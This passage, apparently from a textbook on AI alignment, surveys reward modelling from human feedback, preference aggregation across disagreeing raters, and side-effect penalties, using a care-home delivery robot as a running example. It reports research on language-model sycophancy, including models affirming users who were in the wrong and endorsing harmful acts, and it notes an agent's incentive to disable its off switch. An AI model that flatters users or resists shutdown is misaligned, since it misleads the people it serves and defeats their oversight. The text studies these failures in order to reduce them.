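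*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* turned the method into a research agenda in 2018. It proposed that agents learn what to achieve from people's feedback and how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. It assumed that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, agents trained this way would help people evaluate the next agent. The paper deliberately left open whose preferences an agent should follow, and considered only one agent with one user.

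In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model, GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The reward model's training set contained 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full GPT-3.

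### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe several forms of reward model in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. The kind that Ouyang and colleagues used outputs a number for each response. Another kind is a language model that writes a judgement and can explain it. Developers use both to select training data, to train models, and to pick the best of several responses to a user's question.

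An AI model can also make the judgements. An early system combined a language model's judgements of harmlessness with human judgements of helpfulness, and in later ones a language model supplies the reward directly during training. AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, and developers can have the model apply written principles. For robots, Yu and colleagues describe models that process both images and text. Some measure how closely a camera image matches a description of the task, and others compare images to produce preferences. A designer could ask such a model which of two trips across the common room looks more considerate, but its only information about the home would come from the images and instructions.

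*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the stage of training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows that the reward of a response equals κ log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train on the comparisons directly. In the common room, a perfect fit to the 80 votes at κ = 1 would again send the robot round 31% of the time. Zhong and colleagues report that DPO's implicit rewards generally predict preferences less well than explicit reward models do.

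Developers mainly test a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it puts the preferred response first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure counts all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. An error about a response that the starting model almost never gives has little effect on training. Scoring a common but mediocre response too low can even help, because training may otherwise get stuck on it. The researchers' own measures, which account for the harm of each error, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, but sometimes still only weakly. A care-home robot's reward model could rank 95 of 100 pairs correctly and still misjudge the route the robot takes most often.

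### What raters see, and who never rates

Raters can judge only what the designer shows them. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints) from their robotics tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Similarly, a two-second clip that follows the tray might not show the residents craning to see the television. A longer clip would help, but it would still miss effects that appear only later, such as a resident who stops coming to the common room.

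Text has the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether a response was potentially harmful. The contractors could not see where a response would appear or who would read it, so answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question and asked instead about features visible in the response, such as whether it insulted a protected group.

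The people a response harms may have no say in how the model is trained. Ouyang and colleagues list the company training the model, its customers, their users and the wider public among those with a stake in the result, but the comparisons came from contractors and the prompts from customers. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, contractors producing the training data were to put helpfulness to the user first, so the data favoured the user over anyone the request might harm. For the final evaluation, the researchers instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying that these were what they really cared about.

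### Approval won by flattery

Raters may also prefer a response because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user when doing so is inaccurate or unwise. It matters for pro-social aims because people often ask chatbots about their conflicts with others. A care worker who has quarrelled with a resident might ask who was right. The worker can rate the reply, but the resident will probably never see it.

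Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts. On average the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The accounts of conflicts were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, which included lying and forging a signature. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, one of the models tested, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

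The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the conflict |
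|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The changes are differences between people who received sycophantic replies and people who did not. The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, and all three experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. Still, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the difference in quality at 9%. They also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A reward model fitted to such ratings would give higher scores to replies that leave the other person out.

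### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training strengthens this tendency. They considered prompts that convey a false belief and divided the responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Training increases agreement when the average of exp(r/κ) is higher among the agreeing responses than among the corrections. Suppose a model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, and its reward model scores every agreeing response 1 point above every correction. Training would raise the rate of agreement to 54% with κ = 1 and to 76% with κ = 0.5. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief at the start would change very little.

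A reward model can acquire this bias from its raters. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people tend to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness. But the reward does not always favour agreement when raters prefer it in most comparisons. The average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses depends on the log-odds of the raters' choices, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time, and in the tenth they choose the correction 95% of the time. The log-odds of choosing agreement average about −0.11, so the fitted reward favours correction overall.

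To see how common the bias is, the researchers took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses led to more agreement with the user's mistake on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and to less agreement on the rest.

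*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two responses loses much of what the rater values but keeps agreement with the user as an easy signal of quality. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong, at least for factual questions, because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. But collecting more comparisons of the same kind from raters with the same bias would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of what those raters prefer.

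### Remedies for sycophancy

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. In the example with a 1-point bias, the penalty is 1, which returns the rate of agreement to 30%. This does not remove the sycophancy the model already had. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a program picked the highest-scoring of several responses.

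Such a penalty requires a program that can detect agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a model trained against a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Social questions are harder than trivia questions because there may be no agreed answer, for example, to whether the care worker or the resident was right.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest changing who gives the feedback. They expect more bias when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Independent raters might help, but they have not tested this. They see their analysis as some support for feedback based on written rules or AI judges, which might avoid human raters' biases. But an AI judge could have its own biases, and neither change would give the resident a say.

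In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's sycophantic replies had much the same effect on people's judgements and their willingness to make amends whether the style was warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed a person or an AI had written them. A warning that the advice comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent these effects.

### What a comparison leaves out about norms

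A norm separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour, but comparisons only rank behaviour. If 80 of 100 people prefer the long route, both routes may be acceptable, or neither may be. Since the loss depends only on differences between rewards, the reward model has no built-in zero to mark the boundary. Ouyang and colleagues set zero at the average score of the contractors' example responses for convenience in training, not to mark what is acceptable. A designer who needs that boundary has to ask people a separate question, such as whether anyone would object.

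Comparison data also seldom record whose standards the rater applied. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one labelled each comparison. A reward model fitted to such data gives each response a single score, even where communities would disagree about it. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit verdicts they used as a standard probably reflect American norms.

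The clips may also leave out the situation. Christiano and colleagues let raters say they could not compare two clips, and excluded those pairs from the data. This is reasonable for a backflip. When raters are judging whether a robot followed a norm, though, "I can't tell" may mean that the answer depends on something the clips don't show, such as whether the residents are asleep or what they have agreed among themselves. Excluding those pairs removes a sign that the reward model needs more context.

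Suppose the designer shows people the robot parking either in a chair that everyone keeps free or against the wall. Outsiders would see an ordinary empty chair and might split evenly, so the two options would get equal fitted rewards. Residents would choose the wall almost every time, so the designer could learn from them that parking in the chair is a problem, provided the designer thought to include that option. But the designer could not tell from their choices whether they object to the robot using that chair or any chair, or that the custom ends when the chair's owner returns at the end of the week.

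## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

A reward model gives each behaviour one score, however many people supplied the comparisons. If raters disagree only because some were careless, pooling their answers helps to cancel the mistakes, but if they want different things, pooling determines whose wishes prevail. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, even when designers mean to stay neutral.

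### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose the care-home robot can take the shortcut past the television, take the detour behind the chairs, or wait for a break in the programme and then cross. The designer asks many people to compare these options two at a time. Of these people, 60% want the tray quickly and rank the options shortcut, wait, detour. The other 40% rank them wait, detour, shortcut.

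| Option | Share preferring it to the shortcut | Share preferring it to waiting | Share preferring it to the detour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wait | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Detour | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Ranking options by these totals is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss puts options in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. When the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted win rates for an option must have the same total as its actual win rates. Options with higher scores always have higher predicted totals, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking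 them by their actual totals.

In this example the best fit gives waiting a reward of 1.55, the shortcut 1.24 and the detour 0. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer waiting to the shortcut and 82% prefer waiting to the detour. These proportions add up to the required 1.4, but only 40% of people actually prefer waiting to the shortcut. A robot trained to maximise this reward would wait, although a majority prefers the shortcut to either alternative.

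That may be a good outcome. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that the Borda count favours widely acceptable options over divisive ones. In this example, nobody ranks waiting last, while 40% rank the shortcut last. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. But the designer never chose between these positions, and small changes to how she collects or processes the data would reverse the result.

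| Change | Shortcut | Wait | Detour | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Wait |
| She leaves out the detour | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | Shortcut |
| She adds three near-copies of the shortcut | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | Shortcut |
| She replaces each pair's votes with the majority verdict | 2 | 1 | 0 | Shortcut |
| The 60% pretend to like waiting least | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Shortcut |

The third row assumes that raters split evenly between near-copies. This case matters for chatbots because many of their responses are paraphrases of one another. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though the designer must still define "close". They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. This step replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many head-to-head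 contests each option wins.

### What the pooled data leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the model's input. Suppose the two groups of raters live in different homes, where the first home's custom is that meals come before television and the second's is that nobody crosses the room during a programme. If the data don't record where each rater lives, the model gives one answer for both homes, which is to wait. Waiting breaks the first home's custom and fits the second's only by luck. If the first home had supplied 70% of the raters, the shortcut would have led by 1.4 to 1.3, and the robot would have crossed during programmes in both homes.

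The data also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which makes little difference to most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each option from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

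With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them. Collecting a second answer from each rater, and recording that both came from the same person, is therefore an improvement that takes little extra effort.

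### When a reward reverses a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one option to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred option higher. Economists call this requirement *Pareto optimality*. But the proof that reward models follow the Borda count assumes that each option can have any score, and real reward models have to calculate scores from features so that they can score behaviour nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that such a reward can rank an option below one that everybody likes less, even when it fits all the raters' complete rankings as well as possible.

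Their proof can be restated for deliveries with two features, speed and quietness. Delivery A has a speed of 2 and a quietness of 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. Suppose 60% of residents value both features, quietness most of all, and rank the deliveries A, B, C. The other 40% find a fast robot alarming, care about nothing else, and rank them C, B, A. The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for speed and 0 for quietness, because B's score is then halfway between A's and C's.

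We can add a near-copy of each delivery. The copy of C is slower by 0.01 and quieter by 0.005, while the copies of A and B are just slightly slower. Both groups prefer the copy of C to C itself, the first because it is quieter and the second because it is slower. Yet the fitted reward is lower for the copy than for C, because the new comparisons barely change the weights and the weight on speed is still positive.

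Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When raters disagree, large weights increase the loss because they produce confident predictions that are wrong for one group or the other. Fitting the model therefore keeps the weights small and sets them mainly to match comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. The unanimous comparison involves a tiny difference, so getting it wrong adds little to the loss.

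A more flexible reward does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They restored unanimity for linear rewards by changing the data. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference between features equally, all the differences are the same size, and at least two raters want different things, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about options nobody compared. Covering all directions is not enough if the sizes vary with direction. A designer can rescale the differences to a single size, but perfectly even coverage is an ideal that real data can only approximate.

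Ge and colleagues instead replaced the loss with a voting rule. Their rule allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each step the available option that wins the most head-to-head contests. The rule satisfies *pairwise majority consistency*, which means that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the rule returns that ranking. Ge and colleagues presented this as a theoretical result and did not try to outperform existing training methods.

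Fitting a reward by minimising a loss does not guarantee majority consistency, even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two groups want opposite things, majority consistency requires the reward to switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's when the second group grows from 49% to 51%.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) added a correction to each option's score and searched for the smallest total correction that would make a linear reward satisfy both requirements. These corrections cannot be applied to new options, so they also trained the linear part to make fewer violations without them. On a dataset of people's judgements about machine deliberation, it violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a standard linear reward. The gain is modest, and the result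 shows that violations occur in real data as well as in constructed examples.

If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward can match the majority on all three pairs. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that richer features can make such cycles more visible. A crude model that cannot tell A from C hides the cycle but loses information about what people want. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

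### Methods that keep the disagreement

*Pluralistic alignment* covers methods that try to preserve differences between people's preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes three aims. A system can present the range of views that people hold, adopt a particular group's view on request, or give each answer as often as people in some population would give it. A chatbot can do any of these, but adapting to each home suits the robot best. The robot cannot present a range of views, because it must either cross or not cross. If it copied the population by crossing during 60% of programmes, it would regularly break the custom of the second home.

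The methods differ in how they represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each option's single score with a distribution of scores, which is wide when raters differ. They tested this on a dataset where half the comparisons judged how helpful a chatbot's response was and the other half how harmless, with no labels to show which was which. On each half separately, the responses themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores in one version of the model. On the combined data this fell to 53%, which showed that the scores also depended on information missing from the data.

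They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Their other version, which assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, preferred it 32% of the time when it used the average score. When it judged each answer by the very bottom of its distribution, the rate fell to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the standard model's. As with inverse reward design, representing the uncertainty helped only when the planner was also cautious. In the version that uses bell-shaped distributions, comparisons alone do not fully determine those distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this weakness by adding coarse labels of quality.

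The designer can also fit a separate reward for each group. If the designer records which home each rater lives in, the robot can take the shortcut in the first home and wait in the second. This works well when the groups are real communities with their own customs, but someone has to decide where one group ends and another begins. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a good overall match can hide large errors about individual groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose an answer, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

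People within a group also disagree. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares models adapted to particular groups with the models they started from. It cautions that a score for matching a group's opinions does not show what else the adaptation changed. The training data included only each group's most common answer, so the adapted models could not represent the range of views within a group. A resident who dislikes the home's custom would have no more influence on such a model than on a pooled one.

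In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) handle cases where one system must serve every group. Their program groups raters by their pattern of answers, fits a reward for each group, and trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. They also proved that a single pooled reward causes a group at least a certain loss, and that this minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. In one experiment, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored concision. Max-min training did better in this experiment and also with a larger language model.

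*MPO* (2025) notes that training can become unstable with this approach and that the developer has to fit several reward models. Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores, so they cannot show which of two groups is worse off. The designer has to choose a common scale, and a different choice can change the answer. A small group with extreme preferences may also control the result.

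Voting theory offers rules that work directly from the pairwise results, without a single score. A *maximal lottery* chooses an option, or a random mixture of options, that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, and if there is a cycle, it divides the probability among the options involved. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the rule, using an example in which three of five people like blue best but the Borda count picks red. A maximal lottery would pick blue. Halpern and colleagues report that if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a maximal lottery has essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size, with a setting that can move the result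 towards majority rule.

These remedies lead to different behaviour in the common room, even with the same raters. The table assumes each group scores its first choice 2, its second 1 and its third 0.

| Method | What the robot does | Whose view counts |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | Waits | Everyone's rankings, in proportion to numbers |
| Distribution of scores, judged cautiously | Waits | Mostly those who like an option least |
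| A reward for each home | Takes the shortcut in one home and waits in the other | The typical resident of each home |
| Max-min | Waits | The worst-off group, whatever its size |
| Maximal lottery | Takes the shortcut | The majority in each head-to-head vote |
| Proportional influence | Takes the shortcut about 60% of the time and otherwise waits | Each group, in proportion to its size |

These methods rest on different ideas of what is fair, so an experiment can show whether a method achieves its own aim but not which method is right. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even a method built around diversity can select a single target when several would have been acceptable.

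### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think it is a mistake to start by looking for a better way to combine preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences change with time and context. A resident who is waiting for lunch may prefer the shortcut today and still believe that staff should not block the television. A comparison records only the preference. If the designer asks raters whether a behaviour is acceptable and then treats their answers as overall preferences, she confuses two kinds of judgement.

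They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. A tray-carrying robot would follow whatever residents, staff and families had agreed to expect of anyone who carries trays. Different systems could have different standards, so nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences into one reward. Such standards are closer to norms than rankings are, and they would let the two homes keep different customs.

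Defenders of aggregation can fairly reply that reaching an agreement also requires combining preferences. Halpern and colleagues make this point about Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI model judges responses against written principles. The people who write the principles have to combine their own views, and someone has to use discretion when two principles conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter and show that a reward fitted to the resulting votes can favour a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. If both groups of residents shared a home and could not agree on a standard, they would probably have to vote, and would again need to choose a voting rule.

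This reply shows that aggregation can still be necessary when people agree on standards. But it doesn't answer the complaint that comparing routes is the wrong thing to ask of residents. A designer could accept both points by asking residents to vote on what the robot may do instead of on which trip they prefer. It is unclear how well this would work, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda, not a tested procedure. Preference comparisons, by contrast, are already cheap to collect and easy to train on.

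Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject preferences as the target for another reason. They argue that people's sincere and widely shared preferences often damage their own societies. They criticise negotiated standards on the same grounds, because negotiation among people with harmful values could endorse those values. They propose that an AI system should aim to solve the user's problem competently, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law that no preference can override. Within those limits, it can adapt to local conventions and legitimate differences in values.

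They point out that developers already override some preferences, for example by treating flattery as a defect even though users often reward it. Kazeev and Phan would test each part of the floor against something other than approval, such as whether a business plan succeeds or whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. They treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints, so a system could not violate them to get better results. It could help a user write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. If no response satisfied all the constraints, the system would refuse.

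This protects people from some things a majority might vote for, but someone still has to decide what belongs in the floor and how strictly to enforce it. Kazeev and Phan concede that strictness is partly a compromise with what users will tolerate, since people may abandon an assistant that lectures them. In the common room, the floor would stop the robot from blaming the kitchen for a delay when it had been waiting for a break in the programme, even if every resident preferred that excuse. But the shortcut, the wait and the detour are all honest and lawful, so the choice among them would still depend on the residents' preferences and customs.

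## Penalising side effects

An *impact penalty* requires much less evidence of what people want than methods that learn from written rewards, demonstrations, comparisons or votes. The designer reduces the reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, or how much it changes what it could still do there. This may protect a vase even if the designer never thought about vases, because breaking one is an irreversible change.

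### Two choices behind every penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of such a penalty into two choices. One is the *baseline*, the state or course of events against which the penalty measures change. The other is the *deviation measure*, which says how far the present state is from the baseline. At each step the agent receives

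r(s, a) − β × d(s₁; s₁′)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s₁ is the state that follows, s₁′ is the baseline state at the same moment, d is the deviation measure, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent with a strict rule against irreversible change could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The formula does not determine this β, so the designer has to find it.

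### Doing nothing, and since when

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as the agent found it. This works when only the agent changes anything. When people are active too, it gives the agent a reason to stop them, which researchers call *interference*. In a grid world built by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt first.

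The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the good effect of its own task. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

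*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. The penalty compares the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised only once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the falling vase is already part of the baseline by the time it lands. Researchers therefore simulate the future twice, once with the action and once without it, and have the agent do nothing afterwards in both simulations. The vase breaks only in the simulation where the agent drops it.

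Simulation does not solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The paper recommends that baseline for this reason.

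| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | Example of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent arrived | Takes the sushi away from the diner |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Rescues the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves the door open and lets the wind break the vase |

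Closing the door is also offsetting, since it cancels an effect of the agent's own earlier action. People want the agent to cancel the draught but not the rescue, and a baseline contains no information about what people want. Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

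### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But any irreversible act makes the return impossible and so incurs the maximum penalty. An agent that has broken one vase could then break a hundred more without further penalty.

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

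R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With a discount rate γ below 1, it falls as the journey gets longer. With γ = 1, it is just the probability of ever arriving. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all the states x in the set S of possible states:

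d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The max means that states which have become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

Suppose a room contains ten vases, each intact or broken, and we ignore everything else, including the time it takes to move around. While all ten are intact, the agent can reach every combination of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase rules out half the combinations, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds only about 0.001.

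Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in grid worlds, where the unsafe behaviour scored 0 and the best possible behaviour scored 1. In the sushi world, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, so a badly chosen penalty was worse than none. In the world where the agent rescues a vase, the agent scored 0.98 without a penalty. The discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 there with the inaction baseline but did well with the stepwise one. In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or to one side. Neither push allowed a return to the exact starting state, so the simple measure of difficulty of return gave both the same penalty and scored 0 with every baseline. Relative reachability scored close to 1, because a box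 in the corner puts more states out of reach.

With γ = 1, relative reachability does not penalise reversible changes. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so it left no penalty for the agent to cancel, and the agent avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires a figure for every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world. Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), replaces the states with a list of *auxiliary goals*. These are extra reward functions that the agent does not pursue, and the penalty depends on how much an action changes what the agent could earn from them:

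R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return the agent could still get from auxiliary goal i after taking action a. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty the same if all the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by ten. The weight λ has the same role as β.

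The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. In a factory, spilt paint hinders every goal that depends on a clean floor, and broken equipment hinders production of everything the equipment could make. So an agent that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will often keep the right one attainable too, and a designer who later notices a mistake in the reward can still correct it. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and in one grid world five were enough.

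AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better able to do what people want. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can earn nothing from any goal, so disabling the switch raises what it can earn from all of them.

### A vase on the short route

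In a simplified example, a vase stands on the care-home robot's short route, and the designer gives the robot three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Value if the robot does nothing | Value once the vase breaks | Value after blocking the television for a moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a blanket | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Water the plants | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Arrange flowers in the vase | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum of changes | – | 6 | 0 |

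Breaking the vase changes the total by 6, and the scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24, so the scaled penalty is 6/24, or 0.25. The short route scores 14 and the longer route 10, so the robot will avoid the vase only if λ × 0.25 exceeds 4, which means λ must exceed 16. With λ = 20, the short route's score falls to 9, so the robot takes the longer route. If the vase weren't there, the robot would only block the television for a moment. That changes none of the three values, so no value of λ would make it take the longer route.

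The result also depends on the choice of goals. If the designer added seven goals worth 8 each that had nothing to do with the vase, the scale would rise to 80 and λ would have to exceed 53. The example leaves out the small changes in value at every step as the robot moves nearer to some goals and further from others. It also assumes that the robot stays in service after the delivery. In most of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the target ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and incurred the full penalty of λ. Reaching the target earned 1 point, so the agent never went there when λ was above 1. If delivering the tray ended the robot's shift, a weight of 17 would turn the long route's 10 points into −7, and the robot would score higher by staying put.

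A designer can look for a workable penalty weight λ by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Turner and colleagues suggest that this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. The first useful behaviour may still be unsafe.

### Tests in grid worlds and SafeLife

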